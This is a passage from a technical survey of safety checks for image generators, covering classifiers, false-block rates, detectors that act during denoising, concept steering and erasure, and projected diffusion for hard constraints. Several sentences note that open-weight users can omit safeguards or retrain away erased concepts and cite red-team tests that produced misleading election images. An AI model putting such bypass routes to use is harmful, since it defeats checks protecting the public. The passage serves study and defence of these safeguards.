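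A classifier also can't identify a person from the picture alone. A vision-language model may recognise a head of state because its training data contained many photographs of that person, but it has no such reference for the colleague. For its DALL-E generators, OpenAI tried to prevent any picture of a public figure. A wrapper can largely enforce that rule by looking for names in the prompt. With the GPT-4o generator, OpenAI began to allow pictures of adult public figures unless they opt out, and it now blocks only certain depictions of them, such as erotic or hateful ones. The new rule allows satire and history lessons, but enforcing it requires judging what each picture shows the person doing.

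Appearance is only a rough guide to age, since a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may look alike. CLIP's developers, whom CompVis quotes, found that it classified age with about 63% accuracy and gender with over 96%. At launch, OpenAI did not allow the GPT-4o generator to edit photographs of children, so it built a classifier to detect them. On about 4,000 pictures, the classifier found 97% of the 1,113 photorealistic children and missed about 33. Only 80% of the pictures it labelled as children showed one, which left about 270 wrong labels. OpenAI had set it to choose "child" in doubtful cases, so it recognised only 77.6% of the adults, and some young-looking users presumably could not edit their own portraits. An invented person has no date of birth, so the policy for fully generated pictures has to go by apparent age.

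Finally, a realistic picture doesn't show whether the event in it happened. In 2024, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, asked four image generators for misleading election pictures. They produced them in 41% of cases, according to Verdict's *OpenAI and Microsoft AI tools generate misleading election images, study finds*, but ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every request about a candidate. In October 2026, NewsGuard, an organisation that checks the reliability of content, asked Images 2.5 for incriminating pictures of 20 congressional candidates, ten from each party. It received 16, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026). One showed a Senate candidate at a party with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, though there is no evidence that they ever met. OpenAI changed its rule on public figures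 between the two tests, which may well explain the difference.

An 80% failure rate is hard to reconcile with the 0.35% that OpenAI reports for political prompts on Sunburst. NewsGuard's sample is small, but chance alone can't explain a difference that large. NewsGuard asked only for compromising pictures of real, named people. OpenAI's card puts fabricated depictions of real people in the "other" category, with religious satire and several other topics, so a weakness in that area would barely affect the average. The grader may also have accepted some of these pictures. A picture of two people at a party breaks no visible rule, and a grader would reject it only if it recognised both people and had information that the meeting never took place.

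For some election requests, OpenAI avoids this question by changing the style of the picture. ChatGPT now draws scenes of election interference as cartoons, which people are less likely to mistake for evidence, according to a policy quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026). The site's reporter asked twice for a photorealistic picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and got illustrations. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, also got cartoons when it asked the standard version of ChatGPT for photographs of election fraud, Infobae reports. The method works when the request describes a recognisable type of scene, such as ballot stuffing. NewsGuard got realistic pictures when it asked for a candidate at a party, which is not such a scene.

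*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) repeated the Brennan Center's spring tests on six image generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company.

### Words inside pictures

Current generators can fill a picture with legible writing, so a picture can contain anything a chatbot could have written. OpenAI used this ability to give Images 2.5 tests designed for language models. It had the model answer questions on biology and computer security by drawing a picture containing its reasoning and final answer, then graded the answer. Neither version of the model reached the level that OpenAI classes as high capability.

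OpenAI tested Images 2.0 by asking it for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert assessed the results and judged a few accurate enough to be potentially helpful. OpenAI therefore treats both generators as if they had high capability in biology, and has adapted its biological policy for images. It tested the image check on 772 pictures from this area and reports that the check performed about as well as its text checks, but gives no figures.

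A wrapper can extract any writing in the image with character recognition and send it to an ordinary text checker. This helps when a service's image checks cover few categories. OpenAI's free moderation model, for example, checks for hate only in text. But the text checker receives the words without the picture. The caption "Edible" under a photograph of a death cap mushroom could kill someone, though the word and the photograph are each harmless on their own. A vision-language model can judge the two together if it recognises the mushroom.

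### False blocks at four billion pictures a week

OpenAI's later cards report misses in detail but not false blocks. The GPT-4o card reports both, so it shows how adding a check affects each. For that card, OpenAI tested the system on three sets of requests, first with only its prompt and output checks, and then with the chat model also able to refuse.

| Test requests | Misses, checks only | Misses, with refusals | False blocks, checks only | False blocks, with refusals |
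|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Written by a model | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Modelled on real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the outside testers' requests, the refusals reduced misses by 1.6 percentage points but increased false blocks by 8.5. On requests modelled on real use, both changed by only 0.3 points. The first two sets presumably contain many borderline requests, which are the easiest to refuse wrongly, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user is wrongly blocked. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report false blocks, so their lower miss rates may have come with more refusals.

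Even a very low false-block rate affects many people at OpenAI's scale. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports more than 3 billion pictures a week in September, and its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion in November. At the November volume, a false-block rate of 0.1% would stop 4 million acceptable pictures a week, and the 0.4% that OpenAI measured in 2025 would stop 16 million.

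How many of the blocks are correct depends mainly on how rare violations are. If p is the share of pictures that break the policy, r the share of those that the check catches, and f the false-block rate, then:

share of correct blocks = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose one picture in 1,000 breaks the policy, and the image check catches 87.3% of those, as in the Images 2.0 test, but also blocks 0.1% of acceptable pictures (f = 0.1%). Each week it then blocks about 3.5 million violating pictures and 4 million acceptable ones, so 47% of its blocks are correct. If only one picture in 10,000 breaks the policy, only 8% of the same check's blocks are correct.

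A higher threshold would reduce these false blocks but let through more images that should be blocked. Statistical methods can guarantee a limit on one of these two errors for pictures similar to those used to set the threshold. Having people review every block would be impractical, since at 30 seconds a picture, the 4 million false blocks alone would take about 33,000 hours a week, the working time of more than 800 full-time reviewers.

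## Can an unsafe image be caught before it is finished?

An output check on a picture starts only after the generator has finished, so the operator uses the full compute of generation on every picture the check rejects. A check that runs during generation could stop it earlier, as streaming checkers do with text. But a half-denoised picture is noisy everywhere and can still change, unlike the first half of a sentence, which is already final and readable.

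Classifiers built for finished pictures perform badly on pictures with that noise. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing classifiers on rough pictures decoded at step 20 of 50. One flagged every picture from all nine generators, and another caught no unsafe pictures from two of the generators.

Yet the generator determines much of the image's content very early. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2026) gave Stable Diffusion a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first denoising step, then one about a dog on grass for the rest. The finished picture still contained blood, although the latent looks like pure noise after one step.

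Unlike a prompt check, a check at this stage also has information about the seed. Liu and colleagues generated ten pictures with different seeds for each of 7,640 prompts on risky subjects. About 90% of the prompts gave at least one unsafe picture, but only 54% of the pictures were unsafe.

### Estimating the finished latent

The noise matters less if the detector works on the generator's current guess at the finished latent. In a flow-matching model, the mixture of clean latent x₀ and noise ε has simple weights:

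xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

During generation, t falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished latent). The network learns to predict v = ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. If the prediction were exact, subtracting t · v would remove all the noise at once:

xₜ − t · v = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε − t · ε + t · x₀ = x₀

A real prediction v̂ differs from v by some error d, which gives the estimate

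x̂₀ = xₜ − t · v̂ = x₀ − t · d

If a single number in the latent has x₀ = 2 and ε = −1, then v = −3. Suppose the network predicts −2.5, an error of 0.5. At t = 0.8, the current value is −0.4 and the estimate of x₀ is −0.4 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 1.6, which is off by 0.4. At t = 0.2, the current value is 1.4 and the estimate is 1.4 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.9, which is off by 0.1.

At t = 1 the latent is pure noise, so the network's best prediction is the average of all the pictures that fit the prompt. Running a detector on this first estimate is therefore much like checking the prompt. Later estimates look more and more like the picture that this seed will produce.

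The estimate needs no extra run of the network, because the network already computes v̂ at every step. Wang and colleagues, who created the RevGen benchmark, illustrate the estimate with a nine-step model drawing SpongeBob at an old computer. At the third and fourth steps, the decoded latent is still visibly noisy, but the decoded estimate already shows a recognisable scene.

### What a detector can examine

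Wang and colleagues' system, InGuard, applies an image classifier to the estimated latent. A latent usually has more channels (numbers per cell) than the three colour channels of a picture, so they replaced the classifier's first layer and trained the rest in two stages. First, the classifier learned to extract the same features from the latents of ordinary photographs as an unmodified copy extracted from the photographs themselves. Then it learned to recognise pornography, gore and five forbidden cartoon characters, using up to 50,000 estimated latents from the generator it would guard.

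FlowGuard turns the current latent, noise included, into a small picture. The generator's own decoder could do this but is slow, so Yang and colleagues approximate it with a linear one, in which each colour value is a weighted sum of latent values plus a constant. The smallest version has 12 parameters, roughly what it takes to convert the four numbers in each cell of the latent into red, green and blue. The picture is 128 by 128 pixels, blurred and slightly off in colour. A low-pass filter then removes the finest patterns, which at this stage are largely noise, and a classifier judges the rest. Training started with nearly finished pictures and gradually moved to noisier ones. A version trained on only one range of noise levels did worse on clean pictures than on noisy ones.

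The other two designs use activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. Wukong, by Liu and colleagues, is built for the U-Net, the denoising network in the earlier Stable Diffusion models. The U-Net's cross-attention layers match regions of the picture with words of the prompt. Wukong reuses this computation but replaces the prompt with seven words, such as "sexual" and "violence". A small trained network turns the result into a probability for each of seven categories of harm.

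Many generators run their network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and use the difference to make the picture follow the prompt more closely, a technique called guidance. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, CSTI, that takes the difference between the two runs' activations in one middle layer. For each channel, it computes the mean and the root mean square of the differences across the picture. The mean shows the direction of the prompt's effect, and the root mean square shows its size even when positive and negative differences cancel out. CSTI passes these figures from steps 5, 10 and 15 to a linear classifier, which Li and colleagues fitted with only 144 examples of the forbidden concept and 256 harmless ones.

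| | Wukong | FlowGuard | InGuard's latent detector | CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators tested | 3, all with a U-Net | 9, of which 4 unseen in training | 5 | 5 |
| Test data | its own pictures and two public prompt sets | human-labelled pictures from its own data set | RevGen | six nudity and two violence prompt sets |
| Decides after | step 10 of 50 | step 20 of 50 | step 4 of 9, 5 of 10 or 9 of 20 | step 15 of 50 |
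| Result | 86% to 95% accuracy | F1 of 86 to 90 on seen generators, 74 to 88 on unseen ones | F1 at most 1.7 points below a check of the finished picture | catches 92% to 96% of unsafe prompts at 5% false alarms |
| Saved on a stopped request | about 1.9 seconds instead of over 10 | 60% of steps | 50% to 55.6% of steps | 61% to 72% of the time |

### How good are the early verdicts?

Only Wang and colleagues compare their detector with a similar classifier trained on finished pictures. The early detector's F1 is 0.26 to 1.71 points lower, depending on the generator, so waiting for the finished picture adds little accuracy for pornography, gore and well-known characters. Liu and colleagues also claim to match image filters, but they compared Wukong only with filters that judge the prompt, which were 59% to 76% accurate on their own data. They also added ordinary photo captions to the tests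 as harmless examples, and these captions are easy to tell from risky prompts.

Li and colleagues tested CSTI and Wukong on the same prompts, with each threshold set to allow 5% false alarms. CSTI caught 92% to 96% of the unsafe prompts and Wukong 76% to 87%. Wukong was at a disadvantage on two of the five generators because they have no U-Net. Li and colleagues also want to stop risky prompts even when the resulting picture would be harmless, whereas Liu and colleagues trained Wukong on labels of the finished pictures. The comparison may therefore count it as a miss when Wukong correctly predicts a harmless picture. CSTI's input is the prompt's effect on the network, so its high score may show mainly that the generator's own activations are a good basis for checking prompts.

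All four detectors work to some degree within the first steps and then improve. Wukong does better than chance after one step and reaches its best results within ten. FlowGuard's average F1 rises from about 75 at the earliest steps tested to about 95 at the end. At a 5% false-alarm rate, CSTI catches 88.4% of nudity and 85.2% of violence using step 5 alone. Across both categories, it catches 92.2% using step 15 alone and 94.5% using all three steps together.

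Using more steps also reduces false blocks. In Li and colleagues' test, the three-step version of CSTI wrongly stopped 4.2% of harmless prompts, while versions that used only step 5, 10 or 15 stopped 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4%. Li and colleagues had set the working threshold with 200 harmless prompts, so that CSTI stops a generation only if at most 14 of the 200 scored as high as it did. This limits false blocks to about 7.5% for new prompts of the same kind. The single-step rates are above that limit, so the test prompts presumably differed from the 200, and real users' prompts could too. On 1,600 harmless prompts chosen because they resemble risky ones, CSTI wrongly stopped 5.3% on one generator and 8.3% on another, after Li and colleagues had adapted it with 200 similar prompts.

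Fine detail settles last, so an early check suits policies on nudity or blood, which cover large areas, better than policies that depend on small details. The wording of a small sign or the likeness of a particular face may still be unclear halfway through generation, and a blurred picture of 128 by 128 pixels would lose much of that detail even at the end. The tests above provide little evidence about such cases.

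Edited pictures may also need a later decision. When a model generates a picture from text alone, harmful content enters within the first few steps, according to *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026). When it edits an uploaded picture, harmful content from that picture keeps entering through most of the steps. A detector that makes its only decision at step 10 could therefore pass an edit while harmful content is still entering it. All four teams tested generation from text, so their accuracy figures may not hold for editing.

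### InGuard as a complete system

The latent detector is the last of three stages in InGuard. First, a classifier on the generator's own text encoder grades the prompt. On all five generators, InGuard blocks prompts at the highest pornography level, which covers full nudity and sexual acts, and edits those at the two levels below it. The cut-off for blocking gore varies by generator. If a prompt's only problem is a forbidden character, InGuard edits it at this stage and never blocks it. Harmless prompts go through unchanged. The latent detector then checks the picture for every prompt that was not blocked.

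SAGE edits the vectors of the prompt's words. It starts from a list of 34 concepts in English and Chinese, such as "nipples" and "corpse", and selects those that match the predicted risk. To find the words responsible, it replaces each word in turn, encodes the prompt again, and measures how much of the prompt's new vector lies outside the directions of the selected concepts. It then divides the measurement for word i by the average for the other words to get a ratio rᵢ. A ratio above 1 suggests that the prompt is less harmful without word i.

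SAFREE, the earlier method that Wang and colleagues compared with SAGE, uses a hard threshold, so a word just below it stays as it was and a word just above it gets the full edit. SAGE blends the original vector pᵢ with a cleaned version p̂ᵢ, from which it has removed the part that points towards the selected concepts:

new vector = (1 − γᵢ) · pᵢ + γᵢ · p̂ᵢ, where γᵢ = σ((rᵢ − 1 − α) / τ)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, α sets the threshold, and τ, which has different values above and below the threshold, sets how gradual the transition is. A word at the threshold gets an equal mixture of the two vectors. Wang and colleagues call the ratio a heuristic, because replacing one word also changes the vectors of the others. SAGE handles only one forbidden character per prompt, so a scene with both Elsa and SpongeBob may still show one of them.

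Wang and colleagues compared InGuard with an outer guardrail made up of separate classifiers for the prompt and the finished picture. Their safety rate, the share of requests that end in a safe picture or a block, was 44% to 57% with no guardrail, 97.0% to 98.8% with the outer guardrail and 97.9% to 98.8% with InGuard. On four of the five generators, the two guardrails were within 0.3 percentage points of each other. They differed more on harmless requests. The outer guardrail blocked 9.3% to 10.6% of these, while InGuard blocked or noticeably altered 2.6% to 4.5%, a reduction of 57.5% to 73.5%.

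Most of that reduction probably comes from the prompt stage. InGuard's prompt classifier raises fewer false alarms than the separate one. InGuard also edits many of the flagged prompts, often without changing the picture's meaning, while the outer guardrail can only refuse them. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much each stage contributes.

The measures of safety and disturbance also both miss an important kind of error, in which InGuard blocks or alters a harmless picture that came from a risky prompt. The safety rate counts every block as safe, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. The disturbance measure should reveal such overblocking, but it covers only requests where both the prompt and the original picture were harmless. RevGen contains many harmless pictures that came from risky prompts.

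The team also built the benchmark and trained the classifiers on data from the same pipeline. The outer guardrail had the same advantage, so the absolute rates are more doubtful than the comparison. Both systems could do worse with other users and other kinds of harm.

### What stopping early saves

InGuard avoids 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps, but only on requests that its latent detector stops. This figure doesn't account for the time taken by the detector or by SAGE's repeated encoding of the prompt. CSTI's savings are measured in running time. For example, stopping Stable Diffusion XL after step 15 on an Nvidia RTX 4090 took 1.9 seconds, compared with 6.6 seconds for a finished image.

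If few requests are unsafe, the average time saved is small or negative, because the check adds time to every request. By Liu and colleagues' timings, Wukong's classifier adds 0.124 seconds to each request, and stopping at step 10 saves about 6.1 seconds of denoising and decoding. If the operator also keeps an output check, Wukong would save time overall only if it stopped more than about 2% of requests. A service where one picture in 1,000 breaks the policy would not reach that level unless most of the stops were false blocks. Dropping the output check would save more time, but nothing would then catch the unsafe images that the early detector missed.

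Stopping early also saves less time on fast generators. Z-Image-Turbo, the nine-step model that Wang and colleagues tested, needs about 5 seconds per picture, so skipping its last five steps saves less than 3 seconds. Stopping a four-step generator halfway saves only two steps, and a one-step generator has no intermediate stage to check. Many models built for speed also omit the second run that guidance needs, so CSTI has nothing to subtract.

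Yang and colleagues report that FlowGuard's linear decoder cut decoding time from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 and peak memory by over 97%. But Liu and colleagues measured 0.46 seconds to decode a picture from Stable Diffusion XL on an older graphics card, so the 8.1 seconds probably include more than decoding one picture. These savings matter only to an operator who wants to look at intermediate pictures.

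All four methods need access to the generator's internal states. Customers of a closed image service don't have that access, or access to its text encoder. CSTI also needs a separate detector for each generator and each concept, though fitting one takes only a few hundred examples. InGuard's detector needs thousands of latents from each new generator. Producing 50,000 of them would take one chip 3 to 16 days at the speeds Wang and colleagues measured. Training the detector on photographs first reduces the number needed. On one generator, 5,000 latents with that stage gave about the same F1 as 20,000 without it.

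FlowGuard comes closest to a detector that works on any image generator. For a new generator, the operator refits only the linear decoder, using pictures without safety labels, and keeps the classifier. However, FlowGuard is less accurate on some models. It missed about a third of the unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5, neither of which was in the training data.

Generation doesn't have to stop when a detector flags an unsafe image. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) combines detection during denoising with a steering method, trained by reinforcement learning, that turns the unfinished image into a safe one.

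### Pictures generated token by token

If an autoregressive image generator works row by row, a wrapper could decode the finished upper half and run an ordinary image classifier on it, with some uncertainty only at the lower edge. But the upper half of a portrait may contain only a face, and the rows that show whether the person is dressed come later.

The wrapper would therefore have to predict the rest of the picture. StreamGuard's training method for text could carry over, with the generator completing each partial picture several times. Generators that produce a coarse version of the whole picture first would be easier to check, because a detector could judge the full composition early, much as FlowGuard does. Some autoregressive generators also use guidance, so a detector like CSTI might work on them.

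Research on these generators has so far concentrated on changing the model. Han, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *VCE*, explain that existing methods for removing concepts mostly operate on the denoising latent or on cross-attention layers, both of which the token-by-token models they study lack. They instead train the model on pairs of pictures that differ mainly in the unsafe content. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) still describes the safety of such generators as not fully studied, and proposes safer codebooks for the image tokens. Both methods alter the generator, so an operator can't add them from outside.

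## Can the sampling process itself be constrained?

A detector can only stop a generation or let it continue, but a wrapper that controls the denoising loop can also change the unfinished sample to make the result acceptable. How reliably this works depends on the kind of rule. Models learn the concept of gore from examples, and nobody has a formula for identifying it. Other rules can be written as formulas, such as the requirement that a path stay a certain distance from a wall, or that as much water flow out of a region as flows in.

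*ConicFlow* (2026) describes two largely separate lines of research. Soft guidance pushes the sample in a preferred direction but can't guarantee the result. Hard-constraint methods enforce a condition, usually by moving the sample to a point that satisfies it.

### Steering away from a concept

At each step, ordinary guidance combines two noise estimates:

ε̃ = ε(x) + s · [ε(x, p) − ε(x)]

Here ε(x) is the network's estimate without the prompt, ε(x, p) is its estimate with the prompt, and s sets how strongly the prompt counts. A common value is 7.5. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third estimate, ε(x, u), for a text u that lists unwanted concepts such as "violence", "nudity" and "blood":

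ε̃ = ε(x) + s · [ε(x, p) − ε(x) − γ], where γ = μ · [ε(x, u) − ε(x)]

The method computes the weight μ, which lies between 0 and 1, separately for each number in the latent. The weight is 0 wherever the prompt's estimate exceeds the unwanted concept's by at least a threshold λ, which leaves those numbers unchanged.

Suppose that for one number the estimates are 0.10 without a prompt, 0.30 with the prompt and 0.32 with the unwanted concepts. Ordinary guidance gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.20 = 1.60. With λ = 0.025, the safety term applies at full weight, so γ = 0.22 and the result is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.22) = −0.05. If the estimate for the unwanted concepts were 0.20 instead, the result would be 1.60, as with ordinary guidance.

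An operator can change the policy by editing the list of concepts. Of the four recommended settings, all but the strongest leave the first 7 to 15 steps unchanged to preserve the composition. The weakest setting removes superficial blood splatter but not severe injuries. On nude pictures, the medium setting tends to add a bikini, and the stronger ones tend to add something closer to a dress.

Schramowski and colleagues tested the method on 4,703 prompts written by Stable Diffusion users and likely to produce inappropriate pictures. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, yet 39% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 were inappropriate according to two image classifiers. The method's four settings reduced this to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9%. The researchers believe most of the remaining 9% are false alarms. The method also helped with prompts that contain no objectionable request.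 For "Japanese body", the second-strongest setting reduced the share of pictures with nudity from over 75% to 12%.

The strongest setting raised FID from 14.4 to 18.8. FID measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better. But in a user study, participants judged the altered pictures at least as good as the originals about 60% of the time.

### Learning when to intervene

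Safe Latent Diffusion uses the same settings for every picture. Han and Lee instead trained a small controller to choose the strength during generation. The image model stays frozen, so this is still a wrapper. At every fifth of 50 steps, the controller receives summary statistics of the latent and an estimate of how unsafe the picture will be, and outputs a strength a between 0 and 1. The wrapper then computes

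ε̃ = ε̃₀ − 3 · a · d

where ε̃₀ is the ordinary guided estimate. The correction d applies only to numbers that the prompt and the unwanted concept push in the same direction, and it equals the smaller of the two pushes. In the example above, the prompt's push is 0.20 and the concept's is 0.22, so d = 0.20. Even at full strength the estimate falls only from 1.60 to 1.00.

Han and Lee trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which it tries different strengths and learns from a reward. The reward after each intervention rises with the drop in the unsafe score and falls with the size of the change. At the end, the controller receives a further reward if the picture is safe, attractive and close to the prompt. Without the rewards after each intervention, 31% of pictures were inappropriate, compared with 19% when they were included.

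They compared the controller with Safe Latent Diffusion, SAFREE, UCE and RECE. SAFREE edits the prompt's vectors, as *InGuard* does, and UCE and RECE edit the model's weights. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 647 risky prompts. Q16 is an image classifier that was not used to train the controller. A higher CLIP score means a closer match to the prompt.

| Method | What it changes | Flagged by the training detectors | Flagged by Q16 | FID | CLIP score |
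|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 41% | 43% | 14.4 | 0.33 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | noise estimates | 23% | 25% | 18.8 | 0.29 |
| SAFREE | prompt vectors | 21% | 23% | 17.1 | 0.29 |
| UCE | weights | 23% | 25% | 16.4 | 0.26 |
| RECE | weights | 31% | 33% | 17.0 | 0.25 |
| Han and Lee's controller | noise estimates | 21% | 20% | 15.8 | 0.30 |

The controller has a clearer advantage in picture quality than in safety. Its 21% is the same as SAFREE's, and Han and Lee report 19% elsewhere for what appears to be the same test. However, they find a statistically significant gain over SAFREE when they compare the underlying scores instead of counting pictures above a threshold.

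The results for Safe Latent Diffusion are also much worse than in the original study, where the strongest setting left 9%. The detectors probably don't explain the difference, because Q16 was one of the two classifiers in that study. Even with the best of these methods, about one risky prompt in five gives a flagged picture, so an operator would still need an output check.

The controller is also limited by the detectors it learned from. One was OpenAI's moderation service, which doesn't check pictures for hate, harassment or crime, although the test covers all three. The version that Han and Lee name accepts only text, and they don't explain how they used it to score pictures. The Q16 results are therefore more convincing.

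Intervening more often reduces the share of flagged pictures but takes longer. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, intervening at every step left 17% of pictures flagged and took 4.35 seconds per picture, while intervening at every fifth step left 21% flagged and took 2.05 seconds. At every sixth step, the flagged share jumped to 34%.

### Why researchers also change the weights

The company behind a closed service controls the wrapper, but whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to use one. Stable Diffusion came with a separate safety checker. In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues took prompts whose images they knew the checker would withhold and tried them on Lexica, a website that had just added image generation. The site produced the images, apparently without any restriction. Whoever runs the model can leave out Safe Latent Diffusion or Han and Lee's controller just as easily.

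A change to the weights, by contrast, travels with the downloaded file. This is the appeal of Erased Stable Diffusion, a 2023 method that fine-tunes the model to suppress a chosen concept c. It trains a copy of the model so that its noise estimate for c approaches this target, which it computes with the original model:

target = ε(x) − η · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

The target is shifted away from the concept, and η sets the strength of the shift. This is much like Safe Latent Diffusion, except that after training the model produces the shifted estimate by itself. Another early method, Concept Ablation, trains the model to treat the unwanted concept like a chosen substitute.

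*InGuard* notes that such training can also damage harmless concepts related to the forbidden one. A model trained to forget nudity might draw swimmers or classical statues badly. Han and Lee's comparison gives only indirect evidence of this, because they did not test related harmless prompts separately. UCE and RECE had the lowest CLIP scores in the table, so their pictures matched the prompts least well.

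Removal may also be incomplete. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered sexual pictures out of its training data, but not out of the text encoder's. Schramowski and colleagues still found biased nudity in the model's output, and more of it than in version 1.4 with Safe Latent Diffusion. In Han and Lee's tests of attempts to defeat safeguards during generation, models edited with UCE or RECE produced flagged pictures in 52% to 61% of cases, so the edits evidently hadn't removed the ability to draw them.

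Someone who has the weights can undo an edit by training the model further on pictures of the missing concept, or can use a copy from before the edit. Han and Lee did not measure how much further training it takes to restore a concept, which a developer would need to know before relying on removal in an open release.

Removing a concept can also make steering harder, because Safe Latent Diffusion relies on what the model has learned about the content to avoid. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data. Their results suggest that some filtering is compatible with steering, since the two together worked better than either alone.

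### Moving the sample to the nearest permitted point

In constrained decoding, a wrapper enforces a written rule on text by forbidding tokens. A diffusion model has no tokens to forbid, but a wrapper can correct the numbers in the sample. Let C be the set of all samples that satisfy the condition. The projection of x onto C is the point in C that is nearest to x:

P(x) = the y in C that minimises ‖y − x‖²

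Suppose a sample consists of three numbers whose sum may not exceed 1.5, and a denoising step produces (0.5, 0.9, 0.4). The sum is 1.8, which is 0.3 too high. The projection subtracts 0.1 from each number and gives (0.4, 0.8, 0.3). Taking the whole 0.3 from the middle number would also satisfy the limit, but it would move the sample a distance of 0.3 instead of about 0.17.

Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, apply such a projection after every denoising update:

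x ← P(x + γ · g(x) + √(2γ) · ε)

The network supplies g(x), the direction in which the sample becomes more like the training data. The step size γ shrinks as generation proceeds, and ε is fresh random noise. A single projection at the end could also enforce the condition, but repeated projection lets the network adapt the rest of the sample to each correction.

Christopher and colleagues tested this on four tasks. In the first, the model generated microscope-like pictures of a porous material, with dark pixels representing pores, and each picture had to contain an exact number of dark pixels. If a picture needs 20,000 and has 19,400, the projection darkens the 600 light pixels closest to the threshold. Every sample met the condition, even at porosities absent from the training data, and the quality matched that of an ordinary model given the desired porosity as an input. Correcting the pictures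 only once, at the end, made them visibly worse.

The second task was to generate human movement in which the figure neither sinks into the floor nor floats above it. The projected model had no violations, while PhysDiff, an earlier method that uses a physics simulator, had some. But PhysDiff's movements were closer to real ones, with an FID of 0.43 to 0.51 compared with 0.71 for the projected model.

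In the third task, the model planned paths around obstacles, some of which were not in the training data. All the projected paths avoided collisions. An existing diffusion planner succeeded 77% of the time on one set of maps and 53% on the other. Passing its paths to an optimiser afterwards did not raise either rate.

The last task was to generate a video of a falling object, where the law of gravity determines the correct position in each frame. The projection cuts the object out of the frame and pastes it in the right place. The model had learned only from examples with Earth's gravity, but with projection it also placed the object exactly where it should be under the Moon's gravity. The ordinary video model never got the positions exactly right. This constraint covers only one object on a plain background, so the result is weak evidence about physical accuracy in ordinary videos.

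Projection was cheap in two of the tasks and very expensive in the others:

| Task | Seconds per sample with projection | Seconds with an ordinary conditional model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porous material | 26.9 | 18.5 | 1.5 |
| Human movement | 682 | 13.8 | 49 |
| Paths around obstacles | 383 | 0.56 | 685 |
| Falling object | 48.9 | 35.3 | 1.4 |

Most of the extra time for the porous material came from using a different type of diffusion model. The same model with only one final projection took 26.0 seconds, so projecting at every step added less than a second. The projections for movement and paths ran on CPUs instead of GPUs, and Christopher and colleagues had not optimised them for speed.

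An operator can also generate several samples and keep one that passes a test. The ordinary planner could produce more than 600 paths in the time projection takes to produce one, so if half of its paths avoid the obstacles, testing and retrying is much faster. But the planner's success rate varied widely between problems, and on the hardest ones retrying may take a long time or fail. Projection is more useful when acceptable samples are rare, as with porosities absent from the training data.

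### When the guarantee holds

Christopher and colleagues prove their guarantee for convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. The limit on the sum of three numbers defines a convex set, but the positions outside an obstacle do not form one, because a line between two of them can pass through the obstacle.

The pixel-count condition isn't convex either, although Zampini, Christopher and colleagues say it is in *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* (2025). In a two-pixel image where exactly one pixel must be below 0, (−1, 1) and (1, −1) both satisfy the condition, but their midpoint, (0, 0), does not.

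The method still works when C is not convex, provided the final projection moves the sample to a point in C. Convexity makes the nearest point unique and usually easier to find. For obstacles, Christopher and colleagues rely on a numerical solver, which can fail to find a permitted point. Their 100% success rate in tests does not prove that the solver will always find one.

Projection can also enforce physical laws exactly. *Learning Flow Distributions via Projection-Constrained Diffusion on Manifolds* (2026) generates fluid flows in which as much fluid flows in as flows out at every point. A penalty during training trains the model to come close to this condition, and a projection during sampling then enforces it exactly. The penalty makes the projection's corrections smaller, but training alone could not guarantee that the condition holds. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (2026) makes the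 same criticism of methods that add physical constraints only to the training objective.

Satisfying the condition doesn't make the samples representative. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) argues that projection methods don't sample correctly from the permitted part of the distribution, and that repeated projection can bias the results. With the limit of 1.5, for example, projection moves every sample that exceeds it to a sum of exactly 1.5, although most permitted examples in the training data may have lower sums. A sample halfway through denoising is also mostly noise and need not satisfy a condition meant for finished outputs, so it is unclear what to project. *Predict-Project-Renoise* aims to approximate how permitted samples would look at each noise level, and reports fewer violations than other methods. *ProFlow* (2026) replaces the strict projection with an optimisation step that balances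 the physical law against closeness to the model's prediction.

Many conditions have no projection formula, and the newer methods for handling them have different requirements. According to *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026), PCFM needs a differentiable measure of the violation, so that it can compute how each number in the sample affects the violation. HardFlow needs an optimisation solver during sampling. DOIT can use a score that isn't differentiable, but has to query it many times. All three methods make sampling slower. *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows* (2026) aims to guarantee that samples meet the constraints to within a small numerical tolerance, without solving an optimisation problem at every step.

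### Constraints on latents, simulators and classifiers

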